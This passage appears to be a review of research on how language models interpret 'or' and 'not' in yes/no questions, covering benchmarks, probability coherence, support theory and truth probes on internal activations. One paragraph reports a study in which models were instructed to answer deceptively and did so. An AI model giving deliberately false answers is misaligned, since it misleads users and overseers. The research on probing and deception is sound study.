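"Is Marcia allergic to dairy or soy?" can be a yes/no question, answered "yes" if she is allergic to either. It can also be what linguists call an alternative question, about which of the two she is allergic to, and then "yes" is not a proper answer. English speakers mostly tell the two kinds of question apart by pitch. In *The interpretation of prosody in disjunctive questions*, Pruitt and Roelofsen played 24 such questions to 37 American students, splicing the endings so that the same words sometimes rose and sometimes fell in pitch at the end. The students then chose between paraphrases such as "Which of these things did Sally do?" and "Did Sally do any of these things?" They chose the "which" paraphrase 87 percent of the time after a final fall and 13 percent after a final rise.

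A written prompt has no pitch, so a model has to infer from the rest of the text whether a question is asking "which one?" or calling for a yes or no. *Alternative questions and their responses in English interaction* reports that the expected reply to a "which one?" question repeats one of the options, and that such questions often resemble yes/no questions until the speaker finishes. A model that has learned this pattern from human conversation might reply with one of the options, such as "soy". If the instructions allow only yes or no, neither answer fits, and the one it gives reveals little.

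Alternative questions also carry an expectation that exactly one option is true, so this misreading encourages the exclusive reading of "or". Adding "either" doesn't reliably force that reading. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example "Nobody ate either rice or beans", which means that nobody ate rice and nobody ate beans. The French "soit ... soit" normally does force the exclusive reading. Translating a test can also change the meaning of a negated "or". "We didn't close the door or the window" usually means that both stayed open, but its counterparts in Hungarian, Russian, Italian and French mean only that at least one stayed open.

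"Or" can also suggest that the speaker doesn't know which claim is true. Someone who knows that it is raining in Lisbon and dry in Oslo may hesitate to agree that "it is raining in Lisbon or Oslo", although the sentence is true. Grice thought that hearers infer this suggestion. In 2000, the linguist Thomas Ede Zimmermann proposed that it is part of the meaning, so that "A or B" means that A might be true and B might be true. On his account, someone who is sure that A is true and B is false should reject "A or B", and could say yes to A and no to "A or B" without contradiction. Grice's treasure hunt example counts against this, because a parent who knows where the prize is can still tell the children that it is in the garden or the attic.

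Similarly, people who are told "each circle is red or blue" tend to conclude that some circles are red and some are blue. *Analysis of the Neglect-Zero Effect in Large Language Models* (2026) examines whether language models draw such inferences and whether a single mechanism produces them.

People use "or" even more loosely in everyday conversation. The linguist Mira Ariel examined all 1,053 uses of "or" in a collection of recorded American conversations and found many more readings than inclusive and exclusive. In the most frequent one, the options only point to a broader category, as when someone offers "tea or coffee" and means any hot drink. In two others, the speaker isn't necessarily committed to any of the options being true. Models learn from text that people wrote for ordinary purposes, so we shouldn't assume that they treat "or" as logicians do.

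### What "at least one" repairs

Asking "Is at least one of the following true?" removes most of these problems. Naming an option no longer answers the question, and the answer is clearly yes when both claims are true. The phrase may still suggest that the asker doesn't know how many are true, but this is harmless because people who ask questions usually don't know the answer.

However, the new question contains a list and a quantity, while the questions about A and about B are short and plain. If the model answers them differently, the difference might come from the format rather than the disjunction. A simple control is to put A into the long format beside an obviously false claim: "Is at least one of the following true? It will rain in Lisbon on the first of March. Oslo is in Spain." This should get the same answer as the short question about Lisbon, and if it doesn't, the format has changed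 the answer.

### Small changes in the question

In *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026) measured how much the form of a yes/no question matters. They gave 29 models 14,320 short prompts about what follows from claims with words such as "probably" and "might". They turned off reasoning where possible and recorded the first word of each answer.

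The wording made little difference when the question contained no negation. The models' combined accuracy stayed between 68 and 71 percent whether the question began "Is it true that", "Is it correct that" or "Does it follow that". Negation lowered accuracy to 52 percent when the question used "incorrect" or "invalid", and to 34 percent when it used "not correct" or "not valid". Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy fell from 79 to 18 percent, and its share of yes answers rose from 24 to 85 percent.

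A score of 18 percent is far below chance, so the model's answers still depended on the content of the questions. Hasan and colleagues note that "Is it not correct that Savir will come?" can sound like a request for agreement, and someone who thinks Savir will come would naturally answer yes. If Sonnet read the questions that way, it answered about 82 percent of them correctly, and the scoring treated a reasonable interpretation as a logical error.

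One of the fifteen templates tests disjunction directly. The model reads that Savir will probably attend the event, and must answer whether it is probable that Savir will attend the event or give a presentation. The correct answer is yes, because "A or B" is at least as likely as A. Accuracy was 57 percent across these questions and their negated versions, where always answering yes would score about 50 percent.

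The example is easy to misread, which may explain this poor result. People who present at an event normally attend it, so the "or" makes more sense as a contrast between only attending and doing something else. If a model took it to mean "exactly one", the inference would fail, since Savir might well do both. Many models also leaned strongly towards yes or towards no across all the templates. Only nine of the 29 scored above one half both on questions where yes was correct and on those where no was correct.

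The subject matter can change a model's answer even when the logical form stays the same. "A and B" doesn't have to be probable just because A and B are each probable, as the lottery paradox shows. Qwen 3 with 14 billion parameters always rejected this inference when A and B were about two people coming to a party, but only 4 percent of the time when they were about Savir attending an event and giving a presentation. If presenting requires attending, Savir is exactly as likely to do both as to present, so "yes" is a sensible answer in his case even though the inference is invalid in general.

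Models also have trouble with "not" outside yes/no questions. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, asked eight models questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" When a model had answered the question correctly without the "not", it repeated that answer ("Madrid") 37 to 71 percent of the time, depending on the model. Models were more likely to repeat answers they had been more confident in. A test that relies on negated questions may therefore measure how a model handles negation as much as what it believes about the claim.

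### Jev and Qwen on the same questions

*Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) gives the most detailed comparison of "not X" with "Y or Z", using two systems. Jev, which the company TypeSafe released in September 2026, answers a yes/no question with a probability and writes no text. Qwen3.8-27B is an ordinary language model with public weights, which they ran with its reasoning turned off.

The test used 160 items, each with three possible labels. For 100 of them, the system read two sentences and judged whether the first shows the second to be true (entailment), shows it to be false (contradiction), or leaves it open (neutral). People often disagree about these. On one item about screening for substance abuse, 60 of 100 human annotators chose contradiction, 37 neutral and 3 entailment. The other 60 items each paired a medical research question with passages from a study, and the labels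 were affirmative, negative and inconclusive.

For each label, Li and colleagues asked three questions in separate requests. For "neutral", they asked whether the label is neutral, whether it is not neutral, and whether it is either entailment or contradiction. Their tenth question was which label applies. In every prompt, they defined the labels and stated that exactly one applies. This makes the inclusive and exclusive readings of "or" equivalent, so ambiguity between them can't explain any incoherence.

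It also makes bias easy to detect without an answer key. The probabilities of three exclusive labels must add up to 1, so a coherent system gives them an average of one third, whatever the right labels are. Its average for "not X" and "either Y or Z" must each be two thirds. The table compares these targets with the systems' average probabilities, with separate first-word and written probabilities for Qwen.

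| Question | Coherent average | Jev | Qwen, first word | Qwen, written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it X? | 0.333 | 0.380 | 0.238 | 0.342 |
| Is it not X? | 0.667 | 0.674 | 0.498 | 0.713 |
| Is it either Y or Z? | 0.667 | 0.624 | 0.435 | not asked |

Both systems gave the disjunction a lower probability than the sum of the probabilities they gave its parts. The gap was 0.137 on average for Jev and 0.041 for Qwen's first-word probabilities. Qwen's probabilities for the parts and for the disjunction were both far too low, and the two errors largely cancelled, so its smaller gap doesn't make it more coherent. About two thirds of Jev's gap came from probabilities for single labels that were too high, and the rest came from probabilities for disjunctions that were too low.

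Both also gave "either Y or Z" a lower probability than "not X", by 0.050 for Jev and 0.063 for Qwen, although the two descriptions cover the same cases. The pull towards one half that Zhu and Griffiths proposed could explain part of Jev's pattern. Moving one third and two thirds about a quarter of the way to one half gives roughly Jev's averages for single labels and for disjunctions. But the same pull would lower "not X" to about 0.62, and Jev's average was 0.674. The pull fits the averages from Qwen's first word even less well, because those for single labels, disjunctions and "not X" are all too low.

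Sometimes a system gave a single label a higher probability than a statement the label implies, whether that statement was worded as a negation or as a disjunction. The gap exceeded 0.05 in 8 percent of the checks for Jev and 15 percent for Qwen. As with GPT-5's fallacies, a system can then answer yes to the label and no to the statement it implies.

### Two readouts of one model

The readout changed the direction of Qwen's errors as well as their size. With one half as the threshold between no and yes, its first-word probabilities gave a no to both a statement and its negation in 196 of 480 pairs, and a yes to both in only four. Its written probabilities more often gave a yes to both (47 pairs) than a no to both (ten pairs). Jev gave a yes to both in 31 pairs and a no to both in one.

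A model that answers no to both a claim and its negation has not necessarily suspended judgement, though those answers would ordinarily suggest it. On average, Qwen's first-word probability was 0.11 for "the label is entailment" and 0.42 for "the label is not entailment". Someone with real doubts might give each 0.5, but coherent probabilities must add up to 1, so 0.11 for the first requires 0.89 for the second. Qwen's violations were also no smaller on the labels where it was most confident, whereas Jev's average violation fell from 0.142 on its least confident pairs to 0.018 on its most confident.

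Part of the inconsistency may come from the probability Qwen gives to first words other than "yes" and "no". In 30 percent of the disjunction questions, it put less than 0.8 of its probability on those two words together, compared with 1.5 percent for each of the other two forms. Some of the rest may have gone to the two labels, because "Y or Z?" can also be read as a request to choose one. This can't be the whole explanation, because after Li and colleagues dropped those cases, the sum of the probabilities of "X" and "either Y or Z" still differed from 1 by 0.28 on average, down from 0.34.

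The written probabilities have a different weakness: their errors are large when they occur. Seventy percent of them were either 0.05 or 0.95, and because those two values add up to 1, the probabilities were often close to coherent. They missed by more than 0.1 in 12 percent of pairs, compared with 19 percent for Jev's, but their average error was about twice as large (0.122 against 0.064).

Asking "Which label applies?" also changed the probabilities. For the same label, the answers to this question and the yes/no question differed on average by 0.09 for Jev and 0.13 for Qwen's first word. Jev's answers to the choice question always add up to 1, so they don't reveal that its separate yes/no answers add up to 1.14. Putting all ten questions into one request made no difference to Jev, whereas it had nearly removed the incoherence in GPT-OSS-120B's stock forecasts.

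The differences between the systems are well supported. Repeating identical requests showed that a coherent system with Jev's noise would miss by 0.013 from random variation alone, about a fifth of Jev's actual error on negations. The gap between Jev and Qwen's first word also remained on pairs where the two systems gave similar probabilities to X, and after removing labels such as "contradiction", whose negation is a kind of double negative.

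It is less clear that the errors concern logic. Li and colleagues used one wording for the negations and one for the disjunctions, with no paraphrases for comparison. Jev's answers to "not X" and "either Y or Z" differed by 0.060 on average, about as far as its answers to X and "not X" were from adding up to 1. An independent audit they cite found that rewording a question shifted Jev's probabilities about as much as negating it. Some of the incoherence may therefore be ordinary sensitivity to phrasing. The study is also a preprint about two systems. Li and colleagues never asked Qwen for written probabilities of disjunctions, so they can't show whether the shortfall on "either Y or Z" depends on the readout.

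### Support theory

Psychologists have a theory about what happens when a question spells out the parts of a disjunction. Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed support theory in 1994. According to the theory, people judge descriptions rather than the events behind them. Each description has a certain amount of support, roughly the strength of the evidence it brings to mind, and the judged probability of one hypothesis against its alternative is its share of their combined support:

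P(X rather than not X) = s(X) / (s(X) + s(not X))

This makes the probabilities of a claim and its negation add up to 1. The theory also assumes that listing the parts of a description can raise its support but never lower it, because the list reminds people of possibilities they had overlooked or makes them more vivid. In the version that Yuval Rottenstreich and Tversky published in 1997, three exclusive possibilities X, Y and Z satisfy

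s(not X) ≤ s(Y or Z) ≤ s(Y) + s(Z)

So we should expect people to judge "Y or Z" at least as probable as "not X". We should also expect their probabilities for X, Y and Z to add up to at least 1, because the support for "not X" is never more than the support for Y plus the support for Z, and the same holds for "not Y" and "not Z".

In 1978, Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues asked car mechanics how likely it was that a car had failed to start for some reason other than the battery, the fuel system or the engine. The average answer was 0.22, but when the mechanics judged those other reasons one by one, their answers added up to 0.44. Separate judgements of the parts can therefore add up to more than a judgement of the whole. There is less consistent evidence that people judge a single claim more probable when it lists the possibilities than when it describes them vaguely. In 2004, Steven Sloman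 and colleagues found that listing untypical examples can even lower the probability people give.

Jev's three single-label probabilities added up to more than 1 on 159 of the 160 items, as people's tend to. Qwen's first-word probabilities added up to 0.71 on average. Both systems gave "Y or Z" a lower probability than the sum of its parts, which the theory allows. The theory also predicts that "Y or Z" will get a higher probability than "not X", but this happened only with Qwen, for the label "affirmative".

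A likely reason is that each prompt to Jev and Qwen had already named and defined all three labels, so "not neutral" referred to entailment and contradiction as clearly as the disjunction did. Mechanics, by contrast, may not think of a faulty starter motor until someone mentions it. A fairer test would compare a question about a large, unlisted set of possibilities, such as causes of death other than heart disease, with a question that names them. These results also come from single wordings, so whatever lowered the score for "either Y or Z" could have hidden a small effect of spelling out the parts.

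### Reasoning before answering

Hasan and colleagues and Li and colleagues both tested direct answers, so neither study shows what happens when a model reasons first, as some of the models they tested normally do. DeepSeek-R1 was trained to write out its reasoning, and without it the 32-billion-parameter version answered yes to most questions, whatever the right answer was. We may learn little from such results about how the model answers in normal use. The best evidence that reasoning helps is indirect. More reasoning effort made GPT-5.4-mini more consistent on Gu and Chen's reworded questions, but those questions didn't include disjunctions.

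Reasoning could help a model answer "at least one" questions, because it can consider Lisbon, then Oslo, then combine the results, and it can notice that "or" might mean two things. But perfect logic within each conversation doesn't guarantee consistent answers across conversations. Suppose a model reasons its way to a firm yes or no about rain in each city, and reaches yes for Lisbon on 40 percent of runs and, independently, yes for Oslo on 40 percent. When asked whether it will rain in at least one of them, it reasons about each city and combines the two answers correctly, so it says yes on 64 percent of runs.

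If a researcher asks the three questions once each, in separate conversations, the chance of no, no, yes is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.64, or 23 percent. The chance of a yes to at least one city and a no to the whole is 0.64 × 0.36, also 23 percent. The answers therefore contradict each other almost half the time, and half of those contradictions are of the second kind, which doubt was not supposed to explain. Yet the shares of yes answers, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.64, are coherent, which the researcher could see only by repeating the questions many times.

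Reasoning also makes the first-word readout misleading. Once the model has written "so it will probably rain in Oslo", the probability of a final yes will be close to 1, which reflects that reasoning rather than the model's uncertainty before it began. To get a probability from a model that reasons, a researcher has to ask the question repeatedly and count the yes answers, or ask the model to write a probability.

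### A question set that separates the explanations

A researcher can distinguish most of these explanations by asking the model a few questions about the same pair of claims, each in a fresh conversation. For example, the basic questions could be whether it will rain on the first of March in Lisbon, in Oslo, in both cities, in at least one, and in neither. It also helps to ask whether it will rain in exactly one of the cities, and whether it will rain "in Lisbon or Oslo", with the plain "or".

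The next table shows the probabilities expected under four explanations, using the same credences as before (0.4 for each city and 0.7 for at least one). The pull towards one half moves every answer a fifth of the way there, and the lean towards no lowers every answer by 0.1. The last three rows are checks that combine the answers.

| | Coherent, "or" inclusive | "Or" read as "exactly one" | Pull towards one half | Lean towards no |
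|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lisbon | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| Oslo | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| Both | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.00 |
| At least one | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| Neither | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.20 |
| Exactly one | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| "Lisbon or Oslo" | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| *At least one + neither (should be 1)* | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| *Both + exactly one + neither (should be 1)* | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.10 | 0.70 |
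| *"Lisbon or Oslo" − at least one (should be 0)* | 0.00 | −0.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Each explanation predicts a different set of results on the three checks. The pull towards one half shows up only in the question about exactly one city, because the answers to the five basic questions still satisfy every rule that connects them.

A researcher can test how the model interprets a plain "or" by asking whether "A or B" is true when the model certainly knows whether each claim is true. For example, "Lisbon is in Portugal" can be paired with "Oslo is in Norway", so that both claims are true, or with "Oslo is in Spain", so that only one is.

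| Reading of "A or B" | Both true | Only one true | Neither true |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one is true | yes | yes | no |
| Exactly one is true | no | yes | no |
| Each might be true, for all the speaker knows | yes | no | no |

A yes in the last column would suggest a general habit of saying yes. If the model is allowed to answer freely, a reply such as "Lisbon" shows that it took the question as a request to choose between the options.

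The other variations measure how much the answers move when the proposition stays the same. The researcher writes a second wording of every question and also swaps the order of the cities in the five questions that mention both, which makes 24 prompts for each pair of claims. Suppose the answers to two wordings of "at least one" differ by 0.06 on average. Then a gap of 0.06 between the "at least one" answer and what the other answers imply isn't evidence of conflicting views, but a gap of 0.3 probably is.

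Repeating a question shows how much the answers vary by chance. With twenty runs of a yes/no question, a true share of 0.4 has a standard error of about 0.11, too large to detect most of the differences in the table. Averaging over a hundred pairs of claims reduces the error to about 0.01. The researcher can run the whole set with reasoning on and off, and with both written probabilities and yes/no answers. If the pattern "no, no, yes" comes from ordinary doubt, the written probabilities should pass all three checks, and the pattern should persist when the questions are reworded or the cities are reordered.

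## Studies of internal activations

Yes-or-no answers, written probabilities and first-word probabilities all come from the end of a model's computation, where the wording and the method used to read the answer can distort them. When a model's weights are public, researchers can record its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes, and look for a pattern that separates true statements from false ones. If the same pattern also separates true disjunctions from false ones, researchers might be able to use it to tell whether a model treats "A or B" as true, even when its answers are unreliable.

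### How researchers train a truth probe

A language model processes text in a series of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers for every token, which depends on that token and the ones before it. A truth probe is a simple classifier that takes one of these lists and predicts whether the text is true. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, trained probes on several models, mainly the version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. They proceeded roughly as follows:

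1. They collected statements with known truth values, such as "The city of Bhopal is in India" (true) and "Indium has the symbol As" (false). The statements covered six topics: cities, Spanish words, chemical symbols, animals, inventors and assorted scientific facts.
2. They gave the model one statement at a time, without asking anything about it, and recorded the 4,096 numbers it computed for the final token at layer 12.
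3. They fitted a weight to each of these numbers so that the weighted sum was high for true statements and low for false ones.
4. They tested the weights on statements they had left out of the training.

Researchers call the list of weights a truth direction because it defines a direction in the space of possible activations. A standard formula can turn the weighted sum into a score between 0 and 1.

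Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, tested whether the probe itself creates the pattern by replacing the weights of Llama 3.1 8B with random numbers and training probes on the resulting model. They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. On statements about animals, the probes reached 0.50 to 0.58 with random weights and 1.0 with the real ones, so the pattern comes from the model's training. The pattern may still not match truth exactly, since Bao and colleagues think such probes probably detect an overlap between what is true and what people widely accept.

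### Training a probe without labels

In 2022, Collin Burns and colleagues proposed a way to find a truth direction without telling the probe which statements are true. Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, describe this method, which is called Contrast-Consistent Search. The researcher writes two versions of each statement, such as "Cats are mammals. Yes" and "Cats are mammals. No", and records the activations for both. The probe gives them scores *p*⁺ and *p*⁻, and training adjusts its weights to make the following loss as small as possible on average:

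(*p*⁺ + *p*⁻ − 1)² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)²

The first term penalises scores that don't add up to 1. The second penalises pairs in which neither score is close to 0, because otherwise the probe could give everything 0.5. Scores of 0.9 and 0.1 have a loss of 0.01, two scores of 0.5 have a loss of 0.25, and two scores of 0.9 have a loss of 1.45.

The method's loss compares each claim only with its denial, so it doesn't constrain how the score for "A or B" relates to the scores for A and B. Suppose a researcher applies the method to all three claims. Each claim and its denial could score 1 and 0, or 0 and 1, which gives eight combinations. All eight have a loss of zero, including the four that break the truth table for "or". Adding disjunctions to the training data wouldn't help, because the loss would still compare each one only with its own denial. A researcher could add a penalty for scores that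 break the probability bounds on "A or B", but then the scores would respect the bounds because of the penalty, and wouldn't be evidence that the model respects them.

Training a probe to follow the logic of "not" doesn't ensure that it detects truth. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) summarises two criticisms of this method. Levinstein and Herrmann argued that a probe might find some other property that goes along with truth, such as being commonly believed. Farquhar and colleagues proved that for any probe the method finds, an arbitrary other probe has the same loss. On topics left out of training, Bürger and colleagues measured an average accuracy of 85 percent for the method, compared with 95 percent for an ordinary probe trained with labels.

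### Tests on "and" and "or"

Probes trained only on affirmative statements often fail on statements that contain "not". To explain this, Bürger and colleagues approximate the activations for a statement as

topic average + *t* × G + *t* × *p* × P

Here *t* is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, *p* is 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one, and G and P are directions in activation space. The activations for true and false affirmative statements differ by 2(G + P), and those for true and false negated statements differ by 2(G − P). A probe trained only on affirmative statements finds G + P, which stops working on negated statements, where the sign of P is reversed. Bürger and colleagues trained on both kinds of statement, which let them estimate G separately. G distinguished true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.98 across affirmative and negated statements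 together.

They then wrote 500 disjunctions for each topic, such as the claim that Malacca is either in Malaysia or in Vietnam. Half were true. A direction trained on affirmative and negated statements separated true disjunctions and conjunctions from false ones better than a direction trained on affirmative statements alone. Adding conjunctions and disjunctions to the training data made little difference. So a probe trained without disjunctions can still sort them, using much the same direction as for simple statements.

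Negated statements may help because they remove P from the direction. Bürger and colleagues found that true and false statements such as "Fifty-one is larger than sixty-seven" separate along G but not along P. If disjunctions are similar, P only adds noise. Bürger and colleagues' classifier, which uses G and a separate estimate of whether a statement is negated, was more accurate on conjunctions and disjunctions than an ordinary labelled probe or the method of Burns and colleagues.

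The activations seem to contain something specific to compound statements besides G and P, although it contributed little to accuracy. After Bürger and colleagues removed G and P from the training activations, a direction trained on affirmative and negated statements about cities no longer worked on other topics. When they added conjunctions to the training data, the resulting direction worked for conjunctions and disjunctions on other topics.

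Bao and colleagues trained four kinds of probe on affirmative and negated statements from the same collection, then tested them on conjunctions and disjunctions. With Llama 3.1 8B, all four reached an AUROC above 0.5 on both, which was their criterion for success. But for animals, chemical symbols and Spanish words, the probes did notably worse on disjunctions than on conjunctions. Bao and colleagues suggest that the model may find disjunctions harder to interpret. Unfamiliar facts can't explain the difference, because the training data covered the facts in the test. Pronouns can't explain it either, because Bao and colleagues wrote the subject out in full, whereas Bürger and colleagues had used "it" in the second half of most disjunctions. Probes generally did better on more capable models.

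### The models' own answers to these disjunctions

In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) asked seven models to answer "True" or "False" to statements from the same six topics. They built the disjunctions the same way Bürger and colleagues did. The table shows the percentage of correct answers under a neutral instruction.

| Model | Simple statements | "A and B" | "A or B" |
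|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97 | 93 | 53 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 98 | 95 | 90 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 96 | 78 | 63 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 98 | 94 | 81 |
| Mistral 7B | 96 | 89 | 82 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 97 | 94 | 51 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 94 | 90 | 55 |

Half the disjunctions were true, so three of the models did little better than guessing. Reading "or" as exclusive can't explain this in five of the six topics, because their disjunctions never have two true parts. A lack of knowledge doesn't seem to be the cause either. If Llama 3.1 8B judged the parts of the disjunctions as accurately as it judged simple statements, it was wrong about at least one part in at most about 5 percent of cases. But it was wrong about 47 percent of the disjunctions, so in more than 40 percent of cases it would have judged both parts correctly and the whole disjunction incorrectly.

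An instruction to answer deceptively cut Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on simple statements from 97 to 10 percent, but its accuracy on disjunctions stayed at about 53 percent. This shows that the model's answers about disjunctions depended little on whether the disjunctions were true.

If a probe accurately sorted the same disjunctions that a model answered at close to chance, the model would contain information that its answers did not reflect. The results so far only suggest this. Bao and colleagues reworded the disjunctions and mainly tested the version of Llama 3.1 8B without instruction training, whereas Long and colleagues used the version with it. Long and colleagues also tested probes on disjunctions but combined the results with those for other kinds of statement.

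### What the probe may be detecting

Bao and colleagues say that to get the truth of a disjunction right, a model must judge both parts, understand the "or", and combine the two judgements accordingly. A high AUROC, however, requires only the first step.

Suppose a probe's score depends only on how many of the two parts are true, and rises with that number. In five of the six topics, a true disjunction has exactly one true part and a false one has none. A true conjunction has two true parts and a false one has fewer. The probe would therefore have an AUROC of 1 on both disjunctions and conjunctions, even though it doesn't distinguish "and" from "or".

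An even cruder probe that responded only to the last part of the sentence would also count as a success. The true part comes last in half of the true disjunctions, so this probe would have an AUROC of 0.75 on disjunctions in those five topics. On conjunctions, where Bürger and colleagues made each part true with a probability of about 0.71, it would score 0.79. This small gap comes entirely from how the researchers built the two sets, and their construction may also explain part of the weaker performance on disjunctions. But the construction can't explain why Bao and colleagues found a notable difference on some topics and not on others that they built in the same way.

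A better test would join a true statement and a false statement twice, once with "both ... and" and once with "either ... or". Both sentences have one true part, but only the "either ... or" sentence is true, so it should get the higher score. An AUROC calculated separately for conjunctions and disjunctions does not compare these scores.

The accuracies that Bürger and colleagues measured are somewhat more informative, because they require a cut-off between true and false. A probe that only counted true parts and used a single cut-off would have to classify all sentences with one true part the same way. Classifying them as true would make it wrong on 41 percent of the conjunctions, and classifying them as false would make it wrong on every true disjunction in the five topics. Bürger and colleagues' classifier could partly avoid this problem, though, because its estimate of whether a statement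 is negated might shift the cut-off for conjunctions relative to disjunctions.

Another control would be to replace "or" with a meaningless word. If a probe's score for "A or B" stayed the same after the replacement, it would be hard to argue that the score reflected the truth of the disjunction. Sadiekh and colleagues did this for negation, replacing "not" with "ttt" in statements about social groups and similar topics. Scores on their consistency measures got worse in some models but not in others.

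### Whether the scores fit together

Even a probe that classifies every disjunction correctly can give scores that break the probability bounds. In this invented example, a statement counts as true if its score is above 0.5.

| | Score for A | Score for B | Score for "A or B" | Lowest coherent score for "A or B" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A true, B false | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| A false, B false | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

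The probe classifies every statement correctly, with an AUROC of 1 for both simple statements and disjunctions. But in both rows it gives "A or B" a lower score than A, which is impossible for coherent probabilities.

Testing whether this happens in practice would require comparing a probe's scores for A, B and "A or B" within each of many pairs of claims. None of these experiments does this. They test how well a probe sorts disjunctions as a group, which it can do well even if its scores for every pair are incoherent.

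A probe's scores can also shift between kinds of statement, which would complicate the comparison. In one of the tests by Bürger and colleagues, true and false statements about cities separated perfectly, but the classifier still labelled about 200 false statements as true, its only errors, because the cut-off it had learned from other topics was wrong for this one. A similar shift between short statements and disjunctions could make the scores for A and "A or B" look incoherent when only the cut-off had moved. Joining A to an obviously false claim, as in the control for question format, would reveal such a shift.

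It is also unclear what a probe score of 0.7 on a disjunction would mean. Bao and colleagues checked whether probe scores matched the frequency of correct answers in question answering, but for disjunctions they reported only AUROC. Nearly all the statements in these datasets are also about settled facts, such as where Malacca is. Tests on such facts don't show whether a probe could detect that a model is unsure about rain in Lisbon and unsure about rain in Oslo, but confident that it will rain in at least one of them.

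### Dependence on layer, task and instructions

Bürger and colleagues chose a single layer for each model, as did Bao and colleagues. Both chose layer 12 for the Llama 3 models with 8 billion parameters. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes at every layer of four models and found that the results depended heavily on the layer. In the instruction-trained version of Llama 3.1 8B, probes trained on simple statements about cities worked almost perfectly on similar statements from layer 4 onwards. But on negated statements, the probes from layers 4 to 10 nearly always scored false statements above true ones, with an AUROC close to 0. This problem disappeared in the middle layers.

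Poulis and colleagues also measured the share of truth-related variation in the activations that the directions G and P each explain. At layer 7, P accounted for about 38 percent and G for about 10 percent. At layer 12, each accounted for about a third, and in later layers G accounted for the larger share. They conclude that the two-direction pattern Bürger and colleagues described occurs at a transitional stage in the model's processing.

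They didn't test disjunctions, but their results suggest another reason why the probes of Bao and colleagues did worse on them. The model may not have finished combining the two parts by layer 12. Long and colleagues provide some support for this. In the same version of Llama 3.1 8B, their probes worked best at layer 14 for simple and negated statements, but at layer 16 for a mixture of conjunctions, disjunctions and more varied claims.

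A probe's accuracy also depends on the task. Poulis and colleagues tested statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." A probe trained on lists of two cities had an AUROC of only 0.57 on lists of five, while one trained on lists of five reached 0.82. The activations for lists of five separated true statements from false ones, but along a different direction than for lists of two. "At least one of the following is true" also introduces a list, so although this wording best avoids ambiguity in a model's answers, it could be harder for a probe trained on simple statements. It may not be as hard as exact counting, since one true item is enough to make the statement true.

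The direction also changes when someone asks the model to judge a statement. Poulis and colleagues compared probes trained on bare statements with probes trained on prompts that began "Is the following correct?" For simple, negated and conjoined statements about cities, the two kinds of probe had directions almost at right angles in the early and middle layers. A probe trained on bare statements may therefore measure something different from what the model uses to answer a question. To compare probe scores with a model's answers, researchers would do better to train the probe on the same question format.

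### The effect of preceding sentences

A model reads the claims in "A or B" in order, so a probe at the end measures activations that depend on how the model handled A. Schouten and colleagues studied how preceding sentences affect probe scores, using two sizes of Llama 2 and two versions of OLMo. In one of their datasets, a prompt might contain the facts that New York is in the northern hemisphere and that December is in winter there, followed by the claim that New York has its shortest days in June. They compared the probe's score for that claim with and without the preceding facts.

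Relevant facts generally moved the scores in the right direction. One labelled probe on Llama 2 7B, trained on claims without preceding facts, gave an average score of 0.50 when no facts came first, 0.78 when the facts supported the claim, and 0.24 when they contradicted it. But unrelated facts shifted this probe's scores about 0.9 times as much as relevant facts did, and strings of random characters shifted them slightly more than relevant facts did. For a probe trained on claims that followed relevant facts, both ratios were between 0.5 and 0.6. A prompt that called a supporting fact incorrect still raised the first probe's average score to 0.59, so part of the effect may come from merely mentioning the fact.

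This matters for disjunctions because "A or B" mentions A without asserting it. If a model treats A as asserted, a B that conflicts with A will look false. In five of the six topics, the two parts of a disjunction conflict (a city can't be in both Malaysia and Vietnam), whereas the parts of a conjunction are about separate subjects. This might explain why some probes do worse on disjunctions than on conjunctions. But Bao and colleagues noted that difference in only three topics, and cities and inventors have the same structure as those three, so the conflict is at best part of the explanation. Comparing the scores for "A or B" and "B or A" would show how much the order matters.

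Schouten and colleagues also shifted Llama 2 13B's activations for the preceding facts towards "false" along a truth direction. Probe scores fell by up to about ten percentage points for claims that those facts supported, and rose for claims that they contradicted. The direction therefore seems to play some part in how the model relates one sentence to another, although the experiment did not measure the model's answers.

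The same technique could test whether a model combines the parts of a disjunction correctly. Shifting the activations for A towards "true" should raise the score for "A or B" when B is false, but should hardly change it when B is true, because the disjunction is already true. If the score rose by the same amount in both cases, the probe would probably be measuring how many parts are true.

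## Whether consistent answers are evidence of belief

Suppose a model passes every check described so far. Its answers about A, B and "A or B" never contradict each other, its written probabilities stay within the bounds, and a truth probe's results match its answers. Whether the model believes anything about the weather in Lisbon or Oslo still depends on what a belief is, and people who study language models disagree about that.

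### What a model would need to have a belief

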